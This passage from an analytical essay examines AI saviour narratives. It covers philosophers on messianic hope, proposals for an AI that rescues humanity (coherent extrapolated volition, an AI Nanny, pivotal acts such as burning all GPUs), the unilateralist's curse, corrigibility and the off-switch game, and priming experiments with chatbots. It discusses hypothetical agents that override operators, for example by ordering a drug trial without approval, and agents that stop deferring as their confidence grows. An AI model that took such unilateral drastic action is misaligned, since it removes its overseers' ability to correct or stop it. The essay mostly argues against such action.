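Cannon (2008), in *Messianic Postures toward Artificial Intelligence*, dislikes waiting, as the pope does, but draws a very different lesson. He describes three attitudes towards the Messiah. Some people wait passively, others try to create the conditions for his arrival, and others identify with him and take on the work of salvation themselves. Cannon thinks the last attitude is the "most empowering", and he complains that people who expect great things from AI usually picture the rescuer as something outside themselves. He wants people to absorb the technology, as they have partly done with their phones, until human and artificial minds are hard to tell apart.

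His argument assumes that people who expect rescue from outside do less for themselves, and that people who see the rescue as their own job do more. Both assumptions are plausible, and Leo similarly complains that most people are watching from afar and "merely hoping for the best". But doing more does not always produce better results. Cannon admits that some people who identify with the Messiah are rightly considered lunatics. A company founder who takes on that role may be worse than a passive public, because he has the means to act on it.

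Cannon, a transhumanist, answers that the responsibility should be communal, with nobody playing saviour at others' expense. This brings him much closer to the shared work of Nehemiah's wall. He and Pope Leo still disagree about enhancement, which Cannon calls a "sacrament" and Leo regards as a poor substitute for grace, but they agree that people should not expect an external AI saviour.

### Popper's small steps

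Popper made the best-known secular case against plans of salvation in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). A utopian engineer, in his terms, first draws a blueprint of the ideal society and then works out how to build it. A piecemeal engineer looks for the worst evils and tries limited remedies, such as unemployment insurance or a reform of schools. Popper preferred the latter for a reason to do with learning:

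1. Nobody knows enough to predict what will happen when a whole society changes.
2. People can correct their mistakes only if they can tell which change caused which result.
3. When everything changes at once, they cannot tell.
4. So those who want to improve society should change it in steps small enough to check.

He added that rebuilding a whole society takes concentrated power, and that people are afraid to complain to those who hold it, so even a kindly dictator would struggle to find out whether his plan was working.

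Amodei's compressed century would alter medicine, work and government within a few years. If suicides then rose, researchers would struggle to tell which change was to blame. But Popper would not object to the hope for cures. He urged people to fight concrete evils before pursuing abstract goods, because they tend to agree more about the evils. Cancer is a clear example of a concrete evil, so Amodei's list of diseases fits Popper's advice much better than his "age of miracles" does.

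A very ambitious aim can also be pursued in small steps. The campaign against smallpox began with plans to vaccinate nearly everybody. In late 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, ran short of vaccine and gave what he had to people near the known cases. That stopped the outbreak, and other countries copied the method. Still, some changes don't happen in small steps. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single night in 1967, and an agreement to slow AI development would probably fail if only one company tried it.

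In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) Popper offered a second argument, about prophecy. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and nobody can predict today what people will first discover tomorrow, because then they would know it today. So nobody can scientifically predict the course of history. This argument supports the certainty rule but does not rule out honest forecasts. Nobody in July 2026 could have written down the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but Metaculus users could still put odds on its date, even if they did so badly.

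### Jonas and the wager on humanity

Jonas, a German-born philosopher, published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. Its German title is a reply to *The Principle of Hope*, by the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch. Jonas had criticised Wiener's cybernetics in 1953, but this book is about ecological danger and Marxist utopia.

His main argument is that people may gamble their own money, and sometimes their own lives, on a hope, but nobody may gamble the existence of humanity, because nobody owns it. Modern technology makes that gamble possible, and Jonas concluded that people facing it should give the gloomy forecast more weight than the hopeful one. Suppose a project had a 95 per cent chance of ending disease and a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity. Someone who weighs expected benefits would want to compare the lives that could be saved with those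 that could be lost. Jonas would refuse the bet outright, because he thought no improvement could justify risking humanity's existence.

Jonas's rule gives no answer when refusing is also dangerous. If AI turned out to be the best defence against an engineered plague, for example, the forecast would be gloomy with or without it. The rule also needs some threshold of plausibility, since almost any invention can be linked to the end of the world with enough imagination. The threshold poses little difficulty for AI, because the builders themselves describe the danger as real.

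Jonas also attacked Bloch's idea that true humanity does not exist yet. On that view, the suffering of people alive now may seem acceptable if it helps bring true humanity about. Jonas replied that human beings have always been fully human, in both their greatness and their misery. This is a strong objection to Teilhard, who wanted to be rid of the old mankind, but it barely applies to Amodei, who wants to cure the people alive today.

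Jonas's remaining objection is to the leisure in Bloch's utopia, where machines do the necessary work and people devote themselves to hobbies. He thought that once nothing depended on what people did, their hobbies would lose their seriousness and they would lose their dignity. Chess is a partial counterexample. No human has matched the best programs for about twenty years, and millions of people still play seriously. But most of them also have jobs, so chess cannot show how a life of nothing but hobbies would feel.

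### Derrida's promise without a saviour

Derrida wrote his book on Marx when many people in the West thought history had delivered its final verdict. Jacobin's *Jacques Derrida’s Defense of Marx and the Birth of Hauntology* (2021) describes the triumphalism that followed the fall of the Berlin Wall. Francis Fukuyama had supplied its most famous thesis a few months before the Wall fell, when he suggested that liberal democracy was the end point of political development. Derrida (1994), in *Specters of Marx*, answered with what he called the messianic without messianism. He wanted to keep the expectation of justice that runs through Judaism, Christianity and Marxism, and to drop every description of who will bring it and what it will look like. Postone, a theorist of Marx's work, sums it up as a "desert-like" position with no content and no identifiable messiah. The argument goes roughly like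 this:

1. No existing order is fully just, and people it has overlooked can always make new claims on it.
2. To name a saviour or a programme is to settle in advance what will count as justice done.
3. People who think justice is done stop listening to new claims.
4. So people should stay open to a justice still to come, and not name who or what will deliver it.

Soloviy traces the idea to Derrida's reading of two Jewish thinkers, Walter Benjamin and Emmanuel Levinas. Earlier Jewish philosophers had looked for a way to think about time that stayed open to the future and still remembered the past. Mason applies the idea practically, to resist anyone who tries to close down the future. Derrida touches on technology in the French original, *Spectres de Marx* (1993), but he had the media and the "virtual" in mind.

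The trouble is how little the position rules in or out. In the Theopolis Institute's *Derrida, Closet Platonist* (2006), the theologian Peter Leithart objects that Derrida avoids content because any content means choosing, and choosing excludes something. A hospital with ten beds and twelve patients has to exclude somebody, however welcoming its staff may be. The critic Gayatri Spivak complained, in a passage that Gaon quotes, that Derrida's Marx carries "merely the structure of a promise". By Searle's account, that would not even be a promise, since it names nothing that the speaker will do. (Derrida and Searle had quarrelled in print about speech acts in the 1970s.)

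Derrida therefore only partly supports the non-messianic stance. He would oppose a company that claimed its AI would complete history, and his second and third premises explain why such a claim is dangerous even when the company means well. But he keeps the promise and removes its details, whereas under the sponsor rule developers should drop the promise and make a specific claim that others can check.

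### Do better tools make better people?

The online essay *Against Messianic AI* takes aim at one particular hope, that AI will make people morally better. The essayist sets the question out in symbols:

- U(*t*): the thing *t* is beneficial.
- E(*x*, *t*): the person *x* has access to *t* or uses it.
- G(*x*): *x* has moral virtue of her own, whatever her surroundings are like.
- M(*x*): the moral character of *x*, treated as something that can rise or fall.
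- C: the set of choices that *t* puts in front of *x*.

If the claim that good tools make people good means that everyone with access to a beneficial tool is good, it is obviously false. The essayist is more interested in the weaker claim that access to a beneficial tool always makes people better than they were. This is also false, because one internet user may plan a scam and get worse, while another organises help for neighbours and gets better, and a third watches cat videos and stays the same.

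The argument is correct up to this point, but the essayist then says that a tool *cannot* improve character, "as a matter of logic". The essayist claims that there is no "input channel" from the tool's benefits to the person's virtue, because the only link is her choices, and those already express her virtue. On this view, the claim that AI will make people better is unprovable.

That conclusion doesn't follow. Smoking causes lung cancer, even though some smokers never get it. Researchers established this by comparing large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, and logic alone could not have shown it. Similarly, three internet users with three different outcomes show only that the internet's effect on character varies.

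The essay also supplies the missing link between tools and character, which is people's choices. The essayist defines goodness partly by a person's pattern of choices over time, and concedes that social media makes bad choices easier and changes how people behave. If repeated choices help form character, a tool that changes what people choose can change their character. Aristotle thought people develop virtue through repeated action, becoming just by doing just things.

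A small calculation shows that the idea is coherent. Suppose a man is inclined to tell an awkward truth 60 per cent of the time, an assistant that helps him draft difficult messages raises this to 80, and each month of practice closes a tenth of the gap between his own inclination and what he does with the assistant's help. His inclination would reach 62 per cent after one month and about 74 per cent after a year, and he would keep it, at least for a time, if he deleted the app. The numbers are invented, but a consistent example is enough to refute the claim that the idea is logically impossible.

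Experiments can test whether an outside intervention changes people's character. Christopher Blattman, Julian Jamison and Margaret Sheridan randomly assigned 999 men in Liberia, many of them involved in theft or drug dealing, to be offered eight weeks of therapy, $200, both or neither. In therapy, the men practised self-control and tried out a new image of themselves. A year later, those who had received both were committing fewer crimes than those who had received neither, and a follow-up after ten years still found a difference. Therapy differs from a device in that the men had to choose to practise, but the programme affected their character through those choices.

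Most people who write about AI and character worry about change for the worse. Leo says that "every technology shapes those who use it". Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, warns that people who rely on AI to handle complicated decisions may lose their autonomy to whoever arranges the options. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* describes how this could happen with the "Choice Engine" that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed. Users could always overrule it, but it would be right so often that they would stop wanting to. The opinion piece *Towards AI-Assisted Morality* warns that moral judgement could weaken as the sense of direction has among people who follow GPS. The evidence for that comparison is thin. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported in 2020 that heavier GPS use was associated with a steeper decline in spatial memory, but they retested only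 13 drivers. None of these warnings shows that AI has damaged anyone's character. If any of them is right, though, AI can affect character, and in principle it could also improve it.

The essay's strongest point, which still holds, is that an AI system that stopped people from doing great harm would not have made them better, just as a locked till does not make a cashier honest. The essay grants that this would still be a huge achievement. The Vatican note likewise asks whether progress is making people "truly better". Both are fair challenges to anyone who promises moral progress, but they don't apply to Amodei's promise about cancer, because a cure would work even if it left every patient as selfish as before.

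### The case for hope

A defender of the saviour narrative can reply to all of these critics at once:

1. People take on long and costly work only if they hope that it will succeed.
2. Some of that work would save many lives.
3. Critics who teach people to expect no rescue weaken that hope.
4. So the critics' teaching costs lives.

The philosopher William James best illustrated the first premise with a climber who can escape only by a dangerous leap. The climber is more likely to make the leap if he believes he can, so his belief helps make itself true. The smallpox campaign illustrates the second premise. Smallpox was killing perhaps two million people a year in the 1960s. The head of the World Health Organization doubted that anyone could eradicate it, and in 1966 the organization's member states approved the campaign's budget by only two votes. If a few more delegates had been sceptical,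 the loss of life would have been enormous.

Caution can cause harm in smaller matters too. In the Swedish screening trial, 0.21 fewer cancers per 1,000 women were found between screenings with the AI-supported method. If that difference is real, waiting for more certainty would mean about 210 more such cancers in a country that screens a million women. Leo calls for adopting AI more slowly at times, and Jonas's rule could require a halt, but neither man counts the people who would fall ill in the meantime.

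The third step is the weak one. Jonas himself called hope a condition of all action, Leo ends his encyclical with a song of hope, and Cannon wants people to hope for more from themselves. They object to the expectation that somebody else will do the work. James's climber has to jump, and he would be less likely to try if he were confident that a helicopter was coming. Hope for rescue by AI can encourage effort or discourage it. It may lead a young biologist to take up research, or it may persuade a government that it need not cut emissions because a superintelligence will fix the climate.

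Hope doesn't need a guarantee either. Suppose a research programme costs £1 billion and has one chance in ten of saving a million lives. On average it saves 100,000 lives at £10,000 each, which is excellent value. Its sponsors can still say openly that it will probably fail.

The evidence gives little support to exaggeration as a general policy, though great projects may need it if people will not act on one chance in ten. The economist Albert Hirschman suggested something similar in 1967. He thought planners often underestimate a project's difficulties, start it for that reason, and then find ingenious solutions they would not otherwise have looked for. Bent Flyvbjerg tested the idea in 2016 on more than 2,000 projects, mostly in infrastructure. If Hirschman were right, unexpected benefits should usually outweigh unexpected costs, but they did so in fewer than a quarter of cases. This finding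 may not apply to scientific research, where one discovery as valuable as a smallpox vaccine could outweigh a great many failures.

Broken promises can also weaken the hope that later projects need. In 1955 the World Health Organization set out to eradicate malaria. Sri Lanka recorded fewer than 20 cases in 1963 and stopped most of its spraying, but by 1969 it had about half a million cases. The campaign's failure was one reason so many delegates were wary of the smallpox plan.

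Too much hope can harm the woman with cancer more personally. In 1998 Jane Weeks and colleagues reported on 917 patients with advanced lung or colon cancer. Those most confident of living another six months were more likely to prefer treatment aimed at prolonging life over care aimed at comfort. Patients with that preference underwent aggressive treatment more often but lived no longer than similar patients who had chosen comfort. If her chance of recovery is one in five, she has good reason both to hope and to ask what the treatment will put her through.

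## Whether a capable AI system should take it upon itself to rescue humanity

Suppose the AI agent that ordered a human drug trial without its operators' approval turns out to be right, and its compound saves thousands of lives. To decide whether to leave it in charge of the laboratory, the operators still need to know how often such an agent is right when it overrules people, and how much damage it does when it is wrong. An agent here is any system that chooses actions to pursue a goal, and it does not have to be conscious to behave like a saviour.

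Fear, more than enthusiasm, motivated the best-known proposals to have an AI system rescue humanity. Their proponents expected somebody to build a dangerous superintelligence and wanted a safer machine built first.

### Three jobs for a rescuer

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, asked what a superintelligence should aim at if engineers could control its aims. He gave the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition", what he really wants, is box B. An AI built on coherent extrapolated volition would apply this reasoning to the whole species. It would predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where the predicted wishes agreed.

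Yudkowsky's plan is more cautious than it sounds. In his first version, the AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If its predictions become too uncertain, it should leave the problem alone, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky wrote that "honest goodness does not guarantee a good outcome", and he considered appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted result and answer only yes or no. He also saw it as an advantage that humanity would never hand its future to an "external god".

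It is doubtful whether the plan achieves that. Yudkowsky held that between people, the matter is settled once someone has heard the argument and still disagrees. The AI, however, could set aside what people say today in favour of what it predicts they would say later. It might overrule a woman who refuses chemotherapy, for example, because it predicts that a wiser version of her would accept it. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* adds that human values may not converge, in which case the AI would find little agreement to act on.

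Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a less intelligent but more intrusive rescuer. His AI Nanny would be about as far above people as people are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and a huge number of robots. It would block dangerous technologies, help to abolish disease and scarcity, and avoid anything that a strong majority would oppose if they knew of it in advance. After 200 years it would hand over to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel, an AI researcher, argued for it from five premises:

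1. Nobody can halt the advance of technology.
2. Technology lets ever smaller and less skilled groups do ever more damage.
3. People are becoming less able to monitor it and prevent disasters.
4. A Nanny is much easier to build than a superintelligence that can be relied on to turn out well.
5. Permanent limits on new technology are undesirable.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. *Nanny AI* reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that building a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems of building a safe superintelligence. They seem to be right, since the Nanny would have to work out what a strong majority would oppose, which is close to the prediction Yudkowsky's system has to make.

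Goertzel himself found the idea odious and defended it as a necessary evil, as people defend government, although voters can dismiss a government. When he considered the objection that somebody might notice a fatal flaw just after the Nanny took over, his whole reply was "Oops." The time limit is not secure either, since *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also discusses a Nanny that would hold off superintelligence forever.

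A "pivotal act" is a single drastic step meant to prevent catastrophe. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. One example is an AI that copies researchers' minds and runs them fast enough to finish their safety work in time. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis do not count, because the danger from a later superintelligence would remain. The entry compares AI research to dealing cards until either a red ace (a good superintelligence) or a black ace (a bad one) turns up. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, but one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would not.

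Yudkowsky's own example of a pivotal act was to "burn all GPUs", the chips that AI systems run on. He chose it to be frank about how alarming such acts are. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that he would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing over a billion people. This position follows the certainty rule, because it guarantees no outcome, but it clearly breaks the rescuer rule.

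### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that a company which plans to shut down its rivals by force does harm long before it acts. Other institutions will not want to work with it. As it grows, its staff will start to suspect one another of disloyalty. If it builds a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. Employees also change jobs and talk, so competitors learn of the plan, fear an attack and speed up their own work.

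Critch also thought the case for such a plan contained a fallacy. Its defenders reason that an unsafe AGI could kill everyone, and that somebody will eventually build one if the first safe project lets the others continue. They conclude that the first project should stop the others by force. Critch broadly accepted the premises but pointed out that the first project need not do everything itself. It could show outsiders what its systems can do and persuade them to regulate. He even wanted humanity to have some means of disabling runaway AI hardware, provided AI companies were not the ones planning to build it. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* sets out his alternative, in which many acts by many institutions together change humanity's course.

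One commenter on Critch's first post denied that there was a fallacy, arguing that people who favour pivotal acts usually do so because they expect governments not to listen, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Yudkowsky criticised Critch's alternative, one example of which was a worldwide network of devices that would disable any equipment running a rogue AI. He asked who would control the network and what they would do to countries that refused to have their computers monitored. He suspected that the process sounded gentler than burning chips only because Critch had left the violent parts vague.

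This is a fair reply to that example, but it doesn't justify the original plan, since the same questions apply to a company acting alone. Persuasion has had mixed results since 2022. Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development is the kind of thing Critch hoped for, but most of what it proposes depends on other companies and governments agreeing.

Critch was writing about companies that use AI, but his argument is stronger when the AI system itself makes the plan. Rivals would have the same reasons to fear it. He adds that the system might be deceptive or have aims its makers don't understand, so a company could wrongly believe it was carrying out a rescue.

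### Five agents and one drastic act

Good intentions are not enough to prevent harm, even when nobody is deceptive. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several agents who all want what is best for everyone and could each take the same step alone. Suppose five AI systems could each carry out a drastic act that would do harm, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one acts is about 41 per cent. With *N* agents and an error rate of *p*, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For twenty agents with the same 10 per cent error rate, that is about 88 per cent.

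When any one of several agents can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, even if none of them is biased. In the 1850s many Australians could have released rabbits into the wild, and it took only one to do it, Thomas Austin, who thought a few could do little harm.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that an agent in this position should become less willing to act alone, until the group acts no more often than it should. A majority vote does this well, because three of the five would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is under 1 per cent. Even letting one arbitrarily chosen agent decide, such as the tallest, would cut the risk to 10 per cent. If the agents can't communicate, each can demand stronger evidence before it acts, and the more agents there are, the stronger the evidence should be.

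*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the unilateralist's curse afflicts only agents who ignore it. A rational agent would ask why nobody else had acted and lower its estimate. That is correct, and designers should build systems that reason this way, but we can't assume that anyone has. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Five copies of one model might all make the same mistake. The risk would then fall to 10 per cent, but a vote among them would not reduce it further.

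*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a harder objection, which is that historically, people who acted without permission have usually done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with his access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Ellsberg's leak also differs in kind from an AI burning the world's chips, because he gave the public information and left the decision about the war to others, whereas the AI would take the decision away from everyone else.

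The curse also applies to vetoes, so a rule that let any one agent block a rescue would be as faulty as one that let any one agent attempt it. If a rescue would be beneficial but needed all five agents to agree, and each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, they would block it 41 per cent of the time.

### Eight million expected lives

An agent that wants to save as many lives as possible may multiply the number of lives at stake by the probability of success. A 0.1 per cent chance of saving 8 billion people is then worth 8 million expected lives. By this calculation, the agent should carry out a plan with that chance of success even if the plan were certain to kill a million people, because the expected net gain would still be 7 million lives.

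The multiplication is correct, but the agent has no way to tell whether its plan's chance of success is one in a thousand or one in a million. Airlines deal sensibly with risks of less than one in a million because they have records of tens of millions of flights a year. Nobody has a record of attempts to save humanity. It would take about 3,000 failures in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a plan's chance of success was below one in a thousand, and an agent that sets out to rescue the species will get one attempt. If the true chance is one in a million, the plan would save an expected 8,000 lives and kill a million people.

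The harm is also uncertain. If the plan has a 0.2 per cent chance of killing everyone, the expected loss is 16 million lives, which makes the plan terrible even before counting the million certain deaths. An agent can justify or reject the plan by carefully estimating one of these tiny probabilities and ignoring the other.

An agent that compares thousands of plans and chooses the one with the highest estimated value will make matters worse, because it has probably overestimated that plan. In 2006 James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse. It resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that one agent is judging many plans instead of many agents judging the same plan.

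Such an agent would also be easy to manipulate. In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), an unarmed mugger offers Pascal an enormous reward for his wallet. Pascal doubts him, but the mugger can always raise the reward faster than Pascal lowers his estimate of the odds, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Anyone who wanted to misuse a life-saving AI could use the same tactic by claiming that more lives were at stake.

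Small chances of catastrophe should still not be ignored. An uncheckable probability can be a good reason to pay for a telescope that looks for asteroids, since the telescope does no harm if the estimate is wrong, but it is a very poor reason to kill anyone. Even Arbital, which encourages people to look for pivotal acts, describes solid numbers for their effects as unlikely and recommends judging them qualitatively.

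### Designs that decline the role

A "corrigible" system lets people correct it or switch it off. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues explained in "Corrigibility" (2015) why this is hard to achieve. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot pursue the goal afterwards. They considered making the agent indifferent to whether the switch is pressed, but such an agent would also have no reason to keep the switch working.

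Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried another approach in "The Off-Switch Game" (2017), which gives the agent a reason to want supervision. Suppose it thinks a plan is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 8 units of harm:

- If it acts at once, it can expect 1 unit of good on average.
- If it switches itself off, it achieves nothing.
- If it waits for a person who can tell which plan is which and will stop a harmful one, it can expect 5.

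So the system waits. If the person is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 5 − 9*e*, which is still better than acting unless *e* is more than 44 per cent.

But suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that the plan is good. Acting is worth 9.82, and waiting is worth 9.9 − 9.98*e*, so the agent should wait only for a person who errs in fewer than about 1 in 125 decisions. An agent that defers only because it is unsure will stop deferring as it becomes confident, whether or not its confidence is justified. A system convinced that it must save humanity would therefore stop deferring, so its willingness to be stopped has to come from something other than doubt.

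Another way to avoid building a saviour is to give systems smaller jobs. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the usual picture of superintelligence as a single mind pursuing goals and proposed a large collection of AI services, each of which does a bounded task. A service that translates documents or designs proteins has no need to take over the world's robots. But small jobs may not be enough. Arbital notes that Google Maps is perfectly safe but will never prevent a catastrophe, and that most of the interesting tasks require general abilities.

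Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, wants to build AI that has general ability but is not an agent. In "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One produces theories to explain the data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions. The system has no goals of its own. If it were asked about the laboratory's compound, it would put the chance of success at one in five and leave the trial to the operators, so the certainty rule is built into the design.

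Bengio also wants to use it as a guardrail on AI systems that do act. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes serious harm, and the action would go ahead only if the chance was low enough. But predictions can change what they predict, as when a forecast of a bank run causes one, so the designers have to prevent the system from steering events through its answers. Somebody could also turn it into an agent by connecting it to a program that carries out its recommendations.

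### What "guaranteed safe AI" guarantees

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Bengio, sets out a stricter approach. The approach also has separate parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification if the model is right. Sometimes the verifier would prove only that the chance of a violation is below some limit.

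An AI-controlled insulin pump is a simple example. The model describes how the patient's body responds to food, exercise and insulin, and the specification requires her blood sugar to stay above a dangerous level. Suppose the verifier proves that, according to the model, the chance of a breach in any year is below one in a million. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something important, such as another drug she takes, the proof shows only that the overall risk is no more than about 1 per cent. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made the general point in "Probing the Improbable" (2010) that when a calculation gives a tiny risk, the chance that the calculation is wrong usually matters more.

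The guarantee is still valuable, because engineers can argue about the model and improve it. Like the CompCert compiler's guarantee, which held for the parts the proof covered, it has limits. It guarantees a stated property relative to a model, which doesn't establish that the patient will be healthy, let alone that humanity will have a good future. A specification for humanity would have to define harm for eight billion people who disagree about what it is. Developers keep the certainty and sponsor rules by explaining these limits, but break both if they shorten the result to "guaranteed safe" in an advertisement.

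### The duty to rescue

Peter Singer argued in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins his clothes. If being able to help creates this duty, an AI system that could save millions of people would seem to have a far stronger one, or at least its makers would have a strong reason to build it to save them.

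But Singer's principle requires a rescue only when the rescuer would not have to sacrifice anything of comparable moral importance. French criminal law likewise punishes people for failing to help someone in danger only if they could have helped without risk to themselves or others. Wading into a pond meets both conditions, but destroying the world's AI chips would meet neither, because it would put hospitals and power grids at risk.

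Given the duty to rescue, the rescuer rule would be wrong if it forbade rescue altogether. A chatbot should tell a man with chest pains to call an ambulance, and a care robot should catch a patient who falls. Neither has to believe that humanity depends on it, so both actions are consistent with the rule as this report states it. The duty is also consistent with the obligation rule, because a rescuer is obliged to try but not to succeed. The certainty rule is slightly harder to defend, since a firefighter may get a frightened man down a ladder by telling him he will be fine, but "Hold the rail and look at me" usually works too and makes no prediction. The sponsor rule is unaffected, because a duty to build a lifeboat doesn't include a duty to promise that nobody will drown.

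### The harm of doing nothing

A commenter on Critch's second post distinguished two meanings of a "safer" policy, one that is less likely to cause harm and one that is less likely to be followed by harm. When American regulators restricted Covid-19 testing early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk that a bad test would hurt someone, but many more people came to harm because there were too few tests. An AI system that could stop an engineered plague but waited for permission would be safe only in the first sense.

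This objection has force against the rescuer rule. Many people think killing is worse than letting die, but few would think the difference large enough to excuse standing by while millions died. But the objection doesn't show that the system should act whenever it expects to save lives. Someone who counts the deaths that follow inaction must also count those that follow mistaken action, and the five agents act mistakenly 41 per cent of the time.

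The objection does show that waiting causes harm and that somebody should say how much. The drug-laboratory agent could apply the certainty rule by telling its operators how many patients it expects to die for each month of delay, with a range. The rescuer rule remains defensible if people can answer such a warning quickly, but becomes much harder to defend if the warning goes unanswered for six weeks. The obligation rule is unaffected, since nobody has to promise a result to move faster. Developers who hold back a useful system can also keep the sponsor rule while admitting the harm the delay causes.

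### When the system really does know better

Some machines already override people and are right to do so. F-16 fighter jets carry a system that takes control when it calculates that the plane is about to hit the ground. In 2016 it pulled a trainee's jet out of a dive after he had blacked out and could no longer judge the danger himself.

The Boeing 737 MAX also had software that could override its pilots. It relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the crew fought to raise it. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Nobody could have distinguished this case from a justified rescue by looking only at the software's calculations. The fighter's system had a narrow job that engineers had tested many times, the air force had approved its use in advance, and pilots knew about it and could override it.

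Even a very accurate AI system can be wrong most of the times it overrules people, if real emergencies are rare. Suppose people tell a system to stop on 10,000 occasions, and on ten of them stopping would allow a disaster. The system recognises all ten, but it also wrongly predicts a disaster in 1 per cent of the other cases. If it overrules people whenever it predicts a disaster, it will do so about 110 times and be right in ten. That many false alarms would be acceptable from a smoke alarm, because they do little harm, but not from an AI system if each intervention destroys a data centre or starts an untested drug trial.

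The certainty rule survives this objection because it never required a system to feign doubt. A system with good evidence should say plainly that the operators are probably wrong. The obligation rule holds because a system can know better than the operators and still not control the result. The sponsor rule also holds, and a developer who claims that a system has superior judgement should have a record to support the claim. The rescuer rule needs an exception for jobs like the fighter's, where people have tested the system and agreed in advance that it may take over. In other jobs, a capable system can still warn people and refuse to take part in what it thinks will be a disaster.

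If everyone will die unless the system acts, the system knows this, and nobody will listen, then a rule against acting as rescuer gives the wrong answer. *Pivotal acts means something specific* includes the argument that a general distrust of heroism does not help anyone recognise the exception when it arrives, which is true. But developers have to choose how a system will behave before they know which case it will meet, and their choice will apply to every copy. If they permit it to override people whenever it is convinced that humanity is at stake, they also permit it to do so when it is mistaken.

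Operators can reduce the drawbacks of the rule by extending a system's authority as its record grows. Those at the drug laboratory could note every trial the agent would have ordered, compare its judgement with theirs for a few years, and then let it approve the kinds of trial it judges well. However, nobody could build such a record for a plan to save humanity.

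## Experiments and surveys: what promises about AI do to expectations

Some of the investors who heard Amodei say that cancer would be a relic within a decade may have taken it as a guess, and others as a promise. We can't tell from his wording how they took it, but experiments on other audiences give some idea. Researchers describe the same AI system differently to different groups and compare what each group then expects of it. These experiments measure the effect of a description within an hour or so. Opinion surveys reflect everything people have heard over the years, but researchers can't easily use them to separate the effect of promises from the effect of warnings.

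### A chatbot that "cares"

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) asked 310 people to talk to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour and then say whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, one group read that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about their well-being, and a third that it would try to deceive them. About half of each group then talked to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and the rest to a version of ELIZA, the program that had worried Weizenbaum. Among people who used the same program, only the description they read differed.

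With GPT-3, the statements affected people's ratings. *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* reports in its supplementary tables that people who had read that the chatbot cared rated its trustworthiness at 5.13 out of 7 on average, against 4.59 for those who had read that it had no motives and 3.81 for those who expected deception. The gap between "caring" and "deceptive" is about 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call large. The gap between "caring" and "no motives" is only about 0.3, but it is probably the better guide to what advertising can do, because the usual alternative to a flattering description is a neutral one. The caring statement also raised people's opinion of the chatbot's mental health advice, from 3.65 to 4.52.

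None of the statements raised ELIZA's average trustworthiness score, which was about 2 in every group. A favourable statement therefore improved people's opinion of a fluent chatbot but not of a poor one.

MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88 per cent of people who read that the chatbot was caring believed it, compared with only 44 per cent of those who read that it was manipulative.

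The researchers also described a feedback loop in which people who think a chatbot is caring write to it more warmly and get warmer replies. Their tables mainly support a similar loop for suspicion. Among people who came to see GPT-3 as manipulative, both sides' messages grew more negative as the conversation went on. Among those who saw it as caring, their own messages did not become more positive, and the chatbot's became only slightly more positive, with a clear change on just one of the two measures. Even the effect of suspicion is uncertain, since an unpleasant conversation may have caused the suspicion.

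The study's main weakness is that participants could probably guess what the statement was for and may have answered accordingly. They were also judging the chatbot for an imaginary friend, so the result may not carry over to somebody in distress who relies on it for months. The statements were also about the chatbot's motives, and none of them promised that anyone would get better.

### Help that did not exist

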